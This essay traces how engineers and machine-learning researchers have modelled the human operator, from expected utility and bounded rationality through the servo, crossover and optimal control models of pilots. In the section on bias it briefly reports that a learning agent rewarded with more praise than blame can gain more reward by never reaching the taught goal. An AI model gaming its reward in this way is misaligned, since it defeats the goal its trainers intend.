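# The rational human operator: how control engineering and machine learning have modelled the person in the loop

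## What it means to assume a rational human in the loop

A human-in-the-loop system is one whose behaviour depends on a person's actions, judgements or approvals while it runs or learns. Examples include a car with a driver, a power station with a control room, and a chatbot trained on ratings from paid reviewers. Designers of such a system must assume something about what the person will do. Since the 1940s, they have usually assumed that the person chooses the best, or nearly the best, means to a fixed goal. A model based on this assumption is a rational-human model. The person it describes, who steers, monitors or corrects the machine, is the operator.

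Engineers of the 1940s modelled the operator as a servo-mechanism, a device that measures the gap between a target and an output and acts to reduce it. Those of the 1960s modelled the operator as an optimal controller with slow reactions and imperfect senses, and machine-learning researchers have since treated people as noisy but goal-directed sources of data. Over the same decades, psychologists collected evidence that people overlook signals, misjudge probabilities and rely too much on automation.

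### The loop and the person's place in it

Someone adjusting the temperature of a shower is part of a feedback loop. The person feels the water, compares it with the warmth they want, turns the tap and feels the water again. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the companion site to a control-engineering textbook, defines feedback as an interaction in which two or more systems influence each other. The loop is closed when that influence forms a complete cycle and open when the cycle is broken, as in a toaster that heats for a set time however brown the bread gets.

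Open-loop control works as long as nothing unexpected happens. Toronto Metropolitan University's course notes *Types of Control Actions* describe a driver who presses the accelerator to the point that yields 100 km/h on a flat road and holds it there. The car slows on a hill. A driver who watches the speedometer presses harder and recovers the speed, without needing to know the car's weight or that the hill was coming.

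But feedback can also make a system unstable, and it lets measurement errors affect the system's behaviour, according to FBSwiki. In the shower, suppose the water is at 30 degrees, the person wants 38, and the pipe is long. They turn the tap up by eight degrees' worth, feel no change, and turn it up by another eight. A few seconds later the water arrives at 46. So a designer who puts a person in a loop needs to know more than whether the person means well, because reaction time and the size of each correction can determine whether the loop settles at all.

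A person can occupy this loop as a controller, a supervisor or a teacher. The driver is a controller, who takes in information through the senses and acts with the hands and feet. The engineer Thomas Sheridan treated this as the simplest man-machine system, then added a computer between the person and the process. In *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, Sheridan (1984) described supervisory control, in which the computer runs a fast loop with the process while the person runs a slower one around the computer. The supervisor plans, gives the computer commands, monitors the execution, notices when the computer has failed or finished, intervenes in emergencies, and learns from the experience. Most of these tasks involve little steering and a lot of watching and judging.

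In interactive machine learning, a person teaches a system by repeatedly giving it examples, ratings or corrections and seeing how it changes. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes an early case called Crayons, in which users with no training in machine learning painted strokes on a photograph to mark foreground and background. The program estimated the whole outline, and the users painted more strokes where the estimate was wrong. Unlike a driver's mistake, which is over once the driver corrects it, a teacher's mistake can remain in the trained system after the teaching ends.

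The roles of controller, supervisor and teacher overlap. On a Segway, for example, an automatic controller keeps the machine upright while the rider chooses speed and direction. Samad's *Human-in-the-Loop Control and Cyber–Physical–Human Systems* divides the field differently, using four architectural templates that include the human in the plant (the process under control) and the human in the controller. The division used here sorts cases by what the person does, which a model of the person has to represent accurately.

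Some writers also dispute whether "loop" is the right word for much of what it now describes. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, observe that being kept "in the loop" by a colleague only means being informed, while a control loop needs a path by which the effects of an action return to their origin. In their view, systems that help make decisions about people mostly lack that path. They accept that learning from human feedback is a real loop, but add that nobody designed learning loops to provide oversight. The point is fair, and it matters for an official who approves a machine's recommendation to refuse a loan. The official's behaviour still shapes what the system does, so the system is human-in-the-loop in the broad sense. But if no one reports back whether the refusals were right, the official is working open loop, and a bad habit of approving recommendations can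 last for years.

### What "rational" means

The standard definition of rational choice comes from expected utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* sets it out with prospects, which are lists of possible consequences with a probability attached to each. The value of a prospect P is

V(P) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

where each x is a consequence, p its probability, and u(x) its utility, a number for how much the person wants it. A rational person picks the prospect with the highest V. Take utility to be simply money, and consider an even chance of losing €10 or gaining €20. Its value is ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = €5. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the value falls to zero, and a rational person prefers the even chance.

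A person doesn't have to do this arithmetic to count as rational. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that a person whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if maximising V for some utility function. The person must be able to rank any two prospects, and the rankings must not run in a circle. No prospect may be infinitely better than another. Mixing each of two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportions, must not change their order.

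These conditions require only consistency, so someone who wants to drive into a wall can be perfectly rational in doing so. Rational-human models in engineering therefore also assume that the person's goal is the one in the designer's specification, though their builders do not always state this. An operator can depart from the model by pursuing that goal badly or by pursuing a different goal, even competently.

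### Three things called bounded rationality

In 1955 Herbert Simon argued that no real person has the information or computing power that the theory demands. He called the study of more realistic choice bounded rationality, and people have since used the term for several ideas that predict different behaviour.

Economists often take bounded rationality to mean making the best possible choice under fixed limits. *Bounding rationality to the world* (Todd and Gigerenzer, 2003) illustrates this with a used-car buyer who stops looking once further search would cost more than it is likely to gain. The buyer is still optimising, but now takes the cost of search into account. The optimal control model of the 1960s and 1970s likewise treats the human operator as optimising under fixed limits.

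Simon himself proposed satisficing, which means taking the first option that meets a standard instead of searching for the best one. Many psychologists use "bounded rationality" to mean errors that consistently lean in one direction from an ideal chooser's choices. A well-known example is loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated in 1992 that losses count 2.25 times as much as gains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a 2024 meta-analysis found a weaker effect, with a mean of 1.97 and a median of 1.69.

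A hypothetical example shows how much these ideas differ. An operator must pick one of three pump settings at the start of a shift, and the control panel lists them in the order A, B, C.

| Setting | Result of a shift | Expected gain | Value if losses count 2.25 times | Value if losses count 1.69 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | even chance of losing €10 or gaining €20 | €5 | −1.25 | 1.55 |
| B | a certain gain of €4 | €4 | 4 | 4 |
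| C | even chance of losing €20 or gaining €36 | €8 | −4.50 | 1.10 |

A perfectly rational operator who knows all this at no cost picks C. Now suppose the panel shows the details of A at once, but studying the other settings takes time worth €2 in lost output. An operator who optimises under limits knows from past shifts that a full comparison improves on A by €3 on average. That is more than the €2 cost, so this operator makes the comparison, finds C, and ends with an expected €6. If the comparison cost €4, the same operator would stay with A.

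A satisficer whose standard is an expected gain of €3 takes A, the first setting listed, and never looks at C, whatever the comparison costs. If B were listed first, the satisficer would take B. A loss-averse operator who has studied all three settings also takes B, at either estimate of the weight on losses, because B is the only one that cannot lose money. That choice could change if the operator were paid a fixed €20 and the display showed total earnings instead. A would then give €10 or €40, B would give €24, and C would give nothing or €56. If the operator judged these totals from zero, no setting would involve a loss, and the operator would choose C.

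So the same panel yields C, A or B. (Real operators may not be loss-averse over such sums. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments by Eldad Yechiam and colleagues in which people showed no loss aversion when the choice was repeated or the stakes were small.) The remedies differ too. Making the options easier to compare can help the optimiser under limits but not the satisficer, who isn't comparing them.

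Each meaning has its critics. Todd and Gigerenzer object that optimising under limits can demand more of the mind than unlimited rationality does, because the chooser must predict what a search would yield before making it. The choice in the pump example depends on the €3, and it is hard to see how a new operator could know that figure. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) reports that satisficing typically does worse than optimising when the risks are known. Todd and Gigerenzer also object that systematic departure keeps as its norm the optimisation that Simon was attacking. They prefer to ask how well a simple rule fits the environment in which a person uses it, and they point to cases where a rule that ignores information is the more accurate one.

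### What a model of the person is for

Much of the disagreement over rational models arises because people use them for different purposes. A designer may want to predict what the operator will do to work out how the whole system will perform. For that purpose, the model need not describe how the operator thinks. The economist Milton Friedman defended rational models on this ground, arguing that people behave as if they were maximising and that a model need only predict well. Simon replied that good predictions would require studying how people actually decide. The dispute is partly empirical, and engineers have a practical stake in it. In *New Cyber Physical System Challenges for Human-in-the-Loop Control*, Munir, Stankovic and colleagues list several challenges and consider the most important to be incorporating models of human behaviour into the formal methods of feedback control.

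The same model can also serve as a standard for judging actions. Calling an action an error implies that another action would have been better, and a rational model can identify that better action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to arithmetic. Peano's axioms are the standard for correct addition, but they are not a description of how children add or a guide to teaching addition. An experiment in which people violate expected utility is strong evidence against the theory as a forecast of behaviour, but on its own it is only weak evidence against the theory as a standard. Defenders of the rational model are often defending it as a standard when their critics are attacking it as a forecast.

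The model is also used to infer people's goals from their choices, on the assumption that they choose the best means to those goals. Sheridan, in *Automation*, expected the need for this to grow, because human factors specialists, who used to be given the criteria for good performance, would have to infer on the spot what people value. Inference requires more of the model than the other two uses do. Suppose an observer who assumes expected utility watches the pump operator choose B. The observer concludes that the operator is willing to give up money for certainty, and might build an automatic controller that does the same. Yet with a different display the operator would have chosen C. The choice alone doesn't show whether the operator wanted B or chose it by mistake because of the display. Even theorists disagree about some patterns of this kind. Some think people are misjudging probabilities,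 while others think they prefer to act as though the probabilities were different.

### Noise and bias

People depart from a model through noise, which averages out over many choices, and bias, which leans one way and does not average out. Suppose an operator repeatedly estimates the level in a tank that is exactly half full. If each estimate misses by about four percentage points in either direction, the average of a hundred independent estimates will miss by about 0.4 points. If the operator also reads three points high every time, the average will be near 53 per cent, and taking more estimates will not remove the three-point error.

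Noise widens the range of possible outcomes, but a designer can leave a margin for it, and a closed loop corrects many of the individual slips. Bias is harder to remove when the biased person is also the sensor. Someone who feels every temperature as three degrees cooler than it is, and who wants a shower at 38, will steer the water to 41, because the loop is working correctly from a false measurement. Even feedback about outcomes may not correct a bias. In *Behavioral Economics for Human-in-the-loop Control Systems Design*, Protte, Fahr and Quevedo (2020) had people pilot a simulated surveillance drone and found that many flew too much or too little despite immediate feedback about outcomes, or possibly because of it. They contrast this with optimisation by computer, where more information always helps.

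When the rational model is used as a standard, bias is harder to detect than noise. A person who judges the same case twice and gives two different answers shows noise, even if nobody knows the right answer. Bias can be measured only against a norm, so people can dispute a finding of bias by arguing that the norm or the test was unfair. For example, Todd and Gigerenzer cite experiments in which people's well-known overconfidence about general-knowledge questions disappeared once the researchers drew the questions at random instead of selecting them.

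Bias does the most harm to inference. Noise mainly slows it down, because the observer needs more data, but an observer whose model omits the bias grows more certain of the wrong goal as data accumulate. Such a model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the true process. Amershi and colleagues report that people who train a learning agent with rewards tend to give more praise than blame, which can lead the agent to avoid the goal they are teaching. If reaching the goal ends the exercise and each step along the way brings a little praise, an agent that maximizes long-run reward gets more by never reaching the goal.

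Noise in an operator's choices can still cause harm. Random errors average out only over many choices, with time to correct them, and some processes allow only one choice. If an operator's hand slips at random once in a thousand operations, the slip matters little at a shower tap but is serious at a valve that nobody can close again.

In the pump example, the satisficer who takes A instead of C gives up an expected €3 a shift, which a designer could reasonably ignore. But suppose that setting A can also burst a water main, that the warning is on the page comparing all the settings, and that the designer left out an automatic cut-off because a rational operator would have read the page. The same habit can now cause a flood. For any system that relies on a rational-human model, it therefore matters whether a person's departure from the model slightly reduces performance or makes the system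 unsafe.

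## The gunner and the pilot as servo-mechanisms, 1940s to 1960s

A tank gunner in the 1940s could keep a power-driven gun on a moving target by turning a handle to close the gap between the sight and the target. Servo-mechanisms do the same job, and engineers already had equations for them. With an equation for the gunner as well, they could calculate how gunner, motor and gun would behave together before anyone built the turret.

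Aircraft designers had wanted an equation like this for years. But in a 1930 report, quoted by McRuer and Krendel (1974) in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, W. Crowley and Sylvia Skan called the mathematics "almost impossible" because pilots adapt. A pilot who had found the best way to handle one aircraft would change methods, perhaps without knowing it, on moving to another.

By the early 1940s the theory of feedback control had matured, and the war had produced weapons that worked only with a person at the controls. *The Human Operator in Control Systems* (Bekey, 1969) traces research on tracking (keeping an output lined up with a moving target) to tank turrets and anti-aircraft guns. According to *Human Control Model Estimation in Physical Human–Machine Interaction* (Scibilia, Pedrocchi and Fortuna, 2022), engineers represented the soldier as a block in a diagram, with the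 angle between gun and target as input and a force on the gearing as output. They described this block with the same kind of linear equations as any other servo.

### Tustin's linear law and Craik's intermittent servo

Arnold Tustin, an English electrical engineer, tested people aiming a power-driven gun during the Second World War and published his results in 1947. He knew their responses were not really linear. In a linear response, doubling the error doubles the correction, and the response to two disturbances together is the sum of the responses to each. The gunners moved intermittently, and their responses fluctuated. *Linear and Nonlinear Models of the Human Controller* (Gaines, 1969) recounts Tustin's proposal that an "appropriate linear law" might still describe the main part of what they did. His law made the speed of the handle depend on the size of the error and how fast it was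 changing, after a short delay.

Kenneth Craik, a psychologist at Cambridge, also described the operator as a servo, but one that makes intermittent corrections. In *The Operator as an Engineering System* (1947), he argued that a person tracking a target makes a series of separate "ballistic" movements, each of which runs its course once it has started. Gaines notes in *Discontinuities in Tracking Strategies* that, on Craik's account, these movements should appear even when the target moves smoothly. Craik's second paper, *Man as an Element in a Control System* (1948), treated the person as a chain of engineering parts, in which the senses detect the misalignment, the brain computes a correction, the muscles amplify it, and the limbs act as levers.

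Tustin and Craik agreed that the operator was a servo but disagreed about the jerks. Tustin treated them as what was left over after fitting the linear law, while Craik took them as evidence of how the operator worked. In Tustin's account the loop is always closed, whereas in Craik's the operator runs open loop during each movement. Suppose that corrections start every half second, and that the target swerves a tenth of a second after one of them starts. Craik's operator can't begin the next correction for another 0.4 seconds, but would have waited much less if the target had swerved just before a correction was due. Tustin's law has the same fixed delay in both cases.

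Craik's analysis had independent support from a 1931 report by C. W. Telford, which described a "refractory phase" in people's responses to two signals less than about half a second apart. But according to Gaines, researchers lacked the mathematics and the equipment to take Craik's analysis further. The mathematics of continuous linear systems was already available, and for the next twenty years most engineers followed Tustin.

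### The describing function and the remnant

Tustin's approach splits the operator's output into two parts. One is the part that a linear law can produce from the error on the display. Engineers call this law the describing function. The other part is the remnant, which is whatever the operator did that the law does not account for. In symbols, with Y standing for the describing function,

operator's output = Y × error + remnant

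The describing function summarises one person's behaviour on one task. Duane McRuer, an engineer who ran a Californian research company, and Ezra Krendel, a professor of operations research, stressed that a change of conditions calls for a new function, which was the difficulty Crowley and Skan had raised. McRuer and Krendel found a way round it by looking for a pattern in how the function changed.

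McRuer and Krendel illustrated the pattern mainly with records from one professional instructor pilot. The pilot watched a cathode-ray tube that showed only the error, not the target and the aircraft separately. He pressed a stiff stick between thumb and forefinger, and an analogue computer simulated the aircraft. McRuer and Krendel then changed the simulated aircraft and compared the record of the error with the record of the stick.

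| What the stick controls | A real case | What the stick record resembled | Delay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the output | aircraft whose stick commands an attitude | running total of the error | 0.18 |
| Speed of the output | heading of a car at low or moderate speed | the error itself | 0.14 |
| Acceleration of the output | attitude of a spacecraft with its damper off | rate of change of the error | 0.43 |

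(The first row comes from a different and less practised person, so its delay is not quite comparable with the others.)

### The crossover model

Control engineers write these relationships with the letter s. Dividing by s means adding a signal up over time, multiplying by s means taking its rate of change, and exp(−Ts) means a delay of T seconds. A machine whose stick sets a position is K, a constant. One whose stick sets a speed is K/s, and one whose stick sets an acceleration is K/s². The operator's laws in the table are then a constant divided by s, a constant, and a constant multiplied by s, each with a delay. Multiplying operator by machine gives the same form every time:

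operator × machine = w · exp(−Ts) / s

In the crossover model, the pilot's control law changes with the machine, as Crowley and Skan rightly said, but the product of the two keeps its shape, so a designer who knows the machine can work out roughly what the pilot will do. If the machine adds up the stick movements over time, the pilot responds in proportion to the error. If it adds them up twice, the pilot also has to look ahead by responding to how fast the error is changing.

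The number w is the crossover frequency, in radians per second (one cycle per second is about 6.3 radians per second). When the target wanders much more slowly than w, the output follows it closely. When it wanders much faster, the operator's corrections have little effect. The model is named after this frequency and is most accurate near it. McRuer and Krendel say that the model is neither appropriate nor accurate at frequencies far above or below w. It still usually predicts the behaviour of the closed loop, because the exact shape of the operator's response at those frequencies makes little difference to the result.

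When the pilot adapts by looking ahead, the delay in the table roughly triples, from 0.14 to 0.43 seconds. Looking ahead also adds to the pilot's workload, and pilots give poor ratings to aircraft that require a lot of it. The same pilot's delay was only 0.07 seconds with a machine that diverged slowly if left alone.

The remnant appears in these records as small, irregular wiggles. A machine that adds up the stick movements smooths out most of these wiggles, whereas a machine that responds to stick position passes them into the output. McRuer and Krendel provisionally treat the remnant as noise that the operator adds, but some of it may be deliberate. Gaines cites a study by I. A. M. Hall (1963) in which pilots controlling a slow, poorly damped aircraft switched frantically between the two extreme positions of the stick. N. D. Diamantides had seen similar behaviour in 1958 and thought the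 pilots were probing the aircraft to learn how it would respond.

### A worked example, and pilot-induced oscillation

Take an operator with a delay T of 0.3 seconds and a crossover frequency w of 3 radians per second. Phase margin measures how much more lag the loop could tolerate before it became unstable. Lag is expressed as an angle, with 360 degrees for a full cycle, and a loop reaches its limit when the lag at the crossover frequency is 180 degrees. Adding up over time (the division by s) always contributes 90 degrees. The delay contributes w × T = 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 radians, or about 52 degrees. The margin is therefore

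180 − 90 − 52 = 38 degrees

If the operator corrects more strongly, w rises and the margin shrinks. The margin reaches zero when w × T equals π/2, which for a delay of 0.3 seconds means w = 5.2 radians per second. A full cycle then takes 1.2 seconds. The adding-up holds the correction back by a quarter of a cycle, or 0.3 seconds, and the delay adds another 0.3 seconds. The correction therefore arrives half a cycle late, when the error has swung to the other side, and pushes the error further out.

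According to McRuer and Krendel's formulas, this operator's loop settles without oscillating only when w is below about 1.2 radians per second. Between 1.2 and 5.2, the loop oscillates, and the oscillations die away more slowly as w rises. Above 5.2, the oscillations grow.

An operator still has good reason to raise w above 1.2 to track more accurately. McRuer and Krendel give a rule of thumb for a target whose movement is spread evenly over frequencies up to some limit. The mean squared error is about one third of (limit ÷ w)² times the target's mean squared movement. With a limit of 1 radian per second and w at 3, the typical error is about a fifth of the target's typical movement. Raising w to 4 cuts the error to around 15 per cent, but leaves a phase margin of only 21 degrees.

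Trained people settle on a compromise of this kind. When the stick sets a machine's speed, McRuer and Krendel report a crossover frequency of 4.75 radians per second and a delay of 0.18 seconds. When it sets the acceleration, they report 3.25 radians per second and 0.33 seconds. The simple formula gives phase margins of about 41 and 29 degrees, respectively. When the target moves too fast to follow, chasing it harder increases the error, and skilled operators chase it less.

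A pilot-induced oscillation is a swing of the aircraft that the pilot's own corrections sustain or enlarge. In the worked example, this can happen in two ways. The pilot might correct about 75 per cent more strongly than usual, raising w from 3 to 5.2, or might correct as usual while the total delay grows from 0.3 to 0.52 seconds, because the controls respond sluggishly or the aircraft forces the pilot to look further ahead. Each correction would be right for the error on the display if it took effect at once. In this model, the pilot can stop the oscillation by correcting less or letting go of the controls, but may be tempted to correct more as the error grows.

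The crossover model is less useful for explaining how such an oscillation begins, because it describes a pilot who has already adapted. Gaines cites experiments from 1964 in which L. R. Young and colleagues suddenly changed the machine during tracking. People generally adapted within half a second, but the error usually took 1 to 3 seconds to return to its normal level. An aircraft whose swings last 1.2 seconds could go through one or two of them in that time. According to McRuer and Krendel, engineers also often need a fuller model of the arm and the stick to work out how slack in the controls, or a weight attached to the control column, affects these oscillations.

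### The experiments behind the model

Many experiments support the crossover model, but they cover a narrow kind of task. McRuer and Krendel list 19 sets of experiments on following a single error, beginning with Tustin's simulated tank turret. The controls included handwheels, aircraft sticks, rudder pedals and a pencil-like stylus. Jerome Elkind tried 20 different patterns of target movement. A few studies compared simulators with aircraft in flight. Later experimenters usually repeated some earlier conditions, and McRuer and Krendel found the results of the previous ten years remarkably consistent.

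The targets had to look random because people notice the pattern in a regular target and begin to move ahead of it, and then they no longer respond only to the error. A good method was to add several sine waves of different frequencies. The experimenter knew the sum exactly, could repeat it, and could separate the operator's response at those frequencies from the remnant at other frequencies.

The operators were pilots or well-practised simulator pilots, all men, highly motivated and giving the task their full attention in undisturbed surroundings. McRuer and Krendel acknowledge that the resulting figures, with high crossover frequencies and short delays, represent the best performance one can expect of a pilot. They are a sensible starting point for deciding whether an aircraft is flyable at all, but a poor basis for a safety margin, because a tired pilot's longer delay brings the loop closer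 to instability.

Researchers could at least measure some departures from this ideal. In 1951 Lindsey Russell tested an operator who had drunk a lot of alcohol, and found that he made weaker corrections and was much less able to respond to how fast the error was changing. Later researchers used a machine that grew steadily more unstable until the operator lost control. The point of failure measured the operator's delay, and laboratories used this test to study the effects of drugs, fatigue, heat and noise. In all this work, researchers modelled an impaired person as the same kind of servo with worse parameter values. None of the tests would have shown that a pilot was attending to something else or had misunderstood which way to turn.

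### Gaines's criticism and a possible reply

Brian Gaines, an electrical engineer at the University of Essex, argued in 1969 that linear models could mislead even where they were meant to apply. The describing-function method assumes that the signals in the loop follow a bell-shaped distribution and that the machine filters out most of the operator's output that the linear law misses. A good fit to the whole loop may therefore be weak evidence of how the operator behaves.

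He also argued that some of the reported adaptation could be an artefact. Consider a controller that always pushes towards the target with a force of one unit, however large the error. When the typical error is 2 units, the best linear description is a gain of about one half. When the typical error is half a unit, the gain is about 2. The controller appears to lower its gain when errors are large, but it has followed the same rule throughout.

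In one of Gaines's own records, a person tracked a smooth sine wave through a machine whose lag changed during the run. When the lag was about a quarter of a second, the person's output looked like a sine wave made of separate small movements. When the lag was about 0.7 seconds, it became a string of large, rapid pulses. Linear models of the two stretches would differ greatly, although the same person produced both within a few seconds and the records showed no sign of a change of strategy. Gaines called this the "gravest defect" of the describing function. McRuer and Krendel's own data partly support him, since they too found pulse-like stick movements when the stick controlled acceleration.

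In 1965 G. W. Lange built a mathematical model of Craik's idea. It sampled the error about every 150 milliseconds and then drove the hand with full force one way or the other. Its output correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with that of highly trained operators, and its movements resembled theirs far more than a linear model's did. However, Lange tested it only on the simplest machine. Gaines concedes that sampling at fixed intervals does not fit the data, and that nobody had a theory of jerky control as complete as the linear one.

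A defender of the linear model could reply that a designer mostly needs to predict the aircraft's movement, and that whatever the aircraft filters out barely affects that movement. Hall's results support this reply. His pilots' remnant, the part of their output that the linear model doesn't explain, was small (below 5 per cent of their output, by Hall's measure) for much the same aircraft dynamics that they rated as good to fly. A designer who aims for good ratings will therefore tend to get an aircraft for which the linear model works.

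The defender has a better case on adaptation than Gaines allows. The experiments by Young and colleagues included sudden reversals of the error's direction, after which a controller with one fixed rule would have kept increasing the error. People reversed their responses and recovered, so at least some of the adaptation is real.

But the reply about Hall's pilots is weak where safety is concerned, because the linear model did worst with slow, poorly damped dynamics, where a warning is most needed. Gaines reports that two groups of researchers used linear measurements to predict when people would lose control of an unstable machine. To explain the results, they had to add a separate assumption that the operator predicts the input.

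The argument also mattered for the choice of controls, because linear equations suggest giving the operator a continuous stick. In 1964 P. S. Kilpatrick compared such a stick with a simple switch and found no significant difference on some difficult machines. On one that required even more anticipation, the typical error was 50 per cent higher with the stick than with the switch.

### What kind of rationality this was

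The servo model assumed that operators had one goal, to keep the error on the display small. They were rational in the sense that, with practice, they found a way of responding that made the loop stable and accurate on whatever machine the engineer supplied. McRuer and Krendel took most of their rules for predicting that response from measurements, whereas the later optimal control model derived the response from a stated cost function.

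Gaines's jerky operator is no less rational. Mathematicians had shown in the 1950s that the fastest way to move a mass to a new position is to push it as hard as possible for half the time and brake as hard as possible for the other half. An operator who throws the stick from one extreme to the other may be moving as fast as possible, just as a smooth operator keeps the average error low. Both sides assumed that the operator pursued the engineer's goal with great skill, but they disagreed about what that skill was.

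Modelling the operator as a servo-mechanism left out most of the decisions an operator makes before touching the stick, such as which instrument to look at and whether the target is still worth following. Scibilia and colleagues use Jens Rasmussen's division of behaviour into skill, stored rules and reasoning about unfamiliar situations and place the traditional control models mainly under skill.

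Bekey reproduced a 1961 table comparing people with machines. According to the table, people are generally not good at tracking and do it best when changes stay below 3 radians per second, and their performance can decline over time because of boredom, fatigue or distraction. The table lists people as better than machines at monitoring for rare events and making decisions in unfamiliar situations. An engineer who followed it would often have given the tracking to a machine and left the person to watch for unexpected events, a task the servo model had no equations for.

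## The operator as an optimal controller within limits, 1960s and 1970s

A pilot holding a hovering aircraft over one spot has to watch its position and its tilt together, because tilting the aircraft moves it sideways. The crossover model described an operator who follows a single error, so engineers who extended it to several displays had to guess which quantity the pilot was using to control which other. Kleinman and Baron complained in *Manned Vehicle Systems Analysis by Means of Modern Control Theory* (1971) that this took intuition and artistry.

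David Kleinman, Sheldon Baron and William Levison of Bolt Beranek and Newman, a research company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, proposed to calculate a pilot's behaviour instead of measuring it again for each aircraft. They presented their optimal control model at a conference in March 1969 (proceedings published as NASA, 1970). The model gives the best control rule available to someone with a pilot's slow reactions and imperfect senses.

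Baron, in *A Brief Overview of the Theory and Application of the Optimal Control*, stated the new model's underlying assumption that operators with enough motivation and training perform nearly as well as their internal limits and understanding of the task allow. Baron identified this with Herbert Simon's principle of bounded rationality. Others had made similar assumptions, and R. W. Roig had compared people with an optimal controller in 1962. The new model quantified each human limit and included the best available means of compensating for it.

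### From the display to the stick

To use the model, an engineer supplies equations for the vehicle, the statistics of the gusts that disturb it, a list of what the display shows, and a cost function. The cost function specifies what the operator is trying to keep small:

J = average of [q₁x₁² + … + qₙxₙ² + ru² + g(u′)²]

Each x is a quantity such as position or tilt, u is the stick's position, and u′ is its speed. The weights q, r and g set how much each term matters. In the simplest tracking tasks only two terms remain, the squared error on the display and g times the squared stick speed.

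Suppose an operator has a stick that sets the speed of a needle and must keep the needle at the centre of a dial. The operator sees the needle's position and speed, but with random errors. This observation noise grows with the signal, so the typical error doubles if the needle swings twice as widely. The operator also sees everything about 0.2 seconds late.

The next stage is a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a noisy reading with a forecast. Say the operator expected the needle to be 10 mm from the centre and reads 14 mm. If the forecast has an error variance of 4 and the reading has one of 12, the filter moves the estimate a quarter of the way (4 ÷ 16) towards the reading, to 11 mm. A predictor then corrects the estimate for the delay. If the needle is drifting outwards at 5 mm per second, it will have moved another 1 mm, so the best estimate of its present position is 12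 mm. The filter and the predictor both need an internal model, the operator's knowledge of how the machine responds and how the disturbances usually behave.

Control gains are the multipliers that turn the estimate into a command. The engineer solves a matrix equation to find the gains that minimise J. Kleinman and his colleagues set g at 0.00017 for a machine of this kind. That gives a correction of about 6.2 mm per second for each millimetre of error, or 74 mm per second when the needle is at 12 mm, plus a small allowance for the drift.

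Because the cost function penalises fast stick movements, the stick approaches each new command gradually. For this machine, it gets about two thirds of the way in g^(1/4) ÷ √2, or 0.08 seconds. Kleinman and Baron said the penalty could represent the sluggishness of the arm or a trained pilot's habit of moving the stick gently.

Finally, the hand adds its own random error, called motor noise. Kleinman and Baron first tried leaving it out. But with some vehicles, an operator who knows the exact stick movements can add them up to work out part of the vehicle's state perfectly, without using the display. No real pilot can do that, so they added the noise.

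Kleinman gave typical values for these limits in *Towards Modeling Human Information Processing and Control in Economic Systems*, a paper written for economists. The 1969 conference paper gave similar values.

| Limit | Typical value |
|---|---|
| Delay | 0.15 to 0.25 seconds |
| Observation noise | power density about 1 per cent of the signal's mean square |
| Motor noise | power density about 0.3 per cent of the command's mean square |
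| Lag of the hand | about 0.1 seconds |
| Smallest displacement the operator notices | about 0.05 degrees of visual angle |

The finished model is not strictly optimal. An engineer can design the filter and the gains separately, but the proof that this is best assumes that the noise does not depend on the operator's actions. In this model, the noise grows with signals that those actions affect. Kleinman and Baron accepted the result as a reasonable approximation.

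### Fit to measured performance

The first tests used the three standard machines of tracking research, in which the stick sets position, speed or acceleration. Three or four people did each task and were told to keep the mean squared error as small as possible. Baron later presented the results alongside those from two tasks in which people held the attitude of a high-performance aircraft steady.

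| Task | Squared error, measured | Squared error, model | Squared control, measured | Squared control, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stick sets position | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Stick sets speed | 0.13 | 0.12 | 4.2 | 3.83 |
| Stick sets acceleration | 0.014 | 0.014 | 1.43 | 1.28 |
| Aircraft pitch | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.0032 | 0.0034 |
| Aircraft roll | 0.030 | 0.026 | 0.080 | 0.086 |

(The units differ from row to row, so only the measured and modelled figures within a row are comparable.)

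The largest gap is about 13 per cent. The model also reproduced the size of the remnant, which earlier engineers had measured but not derived, and how the operators' responses varied with frequency. When the stick set speed, the crossover frequency was about 4.8 radians per second, almost the same as the 4.75 McRuer and Krendel reported.

These results are only partly predictions, because Kleinman, Baron and Levison set the motor noise by fitting the model to the same data. They also shortened the hand's lag from 0.10 to 0.08 seconds in one task because it fitted slightly better, and lengthened the delay from 0.15 to 0.21 seconds in another. Still, these adjustments are small for three tasks that call for quite different behaviour, and the engineers did not need a separate rule for how the operator adapts to each machine.

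Later tests were harder to pass. *Prediction and Analysis of Human Performance in a VTOL Hover Task*, by Baron and Kleinman, compared the model's predictions with measurements from an independent study of pilots hovering a vertical-takeoff aircraft. The model's settings for the pilot were essentially those used for the simple tracking tasks, and according to Baron most predictions fell within one standard deviation of the data. Kleinman and W. R. Killingsworth made their predictions for a short-runway landing before comparing them with test data, and found very good agreement. T. R. Harvey and J. D. Dillow applied the model to air combat and reported as their major conclusion that it worked.

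The operators in these studies were well practised. For another hovering experiment in the NASA proceedings, Baron and his colleagues used three experienced pilots, each of whom made more than a hundred four-minute training runs. Even then, over 70 per cent of the power in their stick movements was remnant, which the model treats as noise. The model can predict the average size of the errors, but not what the pilot will do at a given moment.

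### Sharing attention between four displays

To model divided attention, Kleinman and his colleagues made the observation noise for a display larger when the operator attends to it less. If the noise ratio is 0.01 at full attention, a display that gets a quarter of the operator's attention has a ratio of 0.01 ÷ ¼ = 0.04. The shares of attention add up to one, so attending more to one display makes observations of the others noisier. An ideal operator chooses the shares that minimize J.

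Levison, Jerome Elkind and J. L. Ward tested this by having people control four separate machines at once. The participants looked straight at one display and followed the other three with their peripheral vision. Their squared errors added up to 1.7 when they did the four tasks one at a time and 4.1 when they did all four together. The model predicted 4.2 for the four tasks together.

The model did less well on the separate displays. On the display people looked at directly, the measured error was 0.27 and the predicted error was 0.49. The other three predictions were wrong by about 15 per cent or less, and the mistakes largely cancelled out in the total. Baron's explanation is that moving attention between displays barely changed the total, so people had little reason to look for the best way to divide it and may not have had the feedback they needed to find it. Individual habits then made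 more difference.

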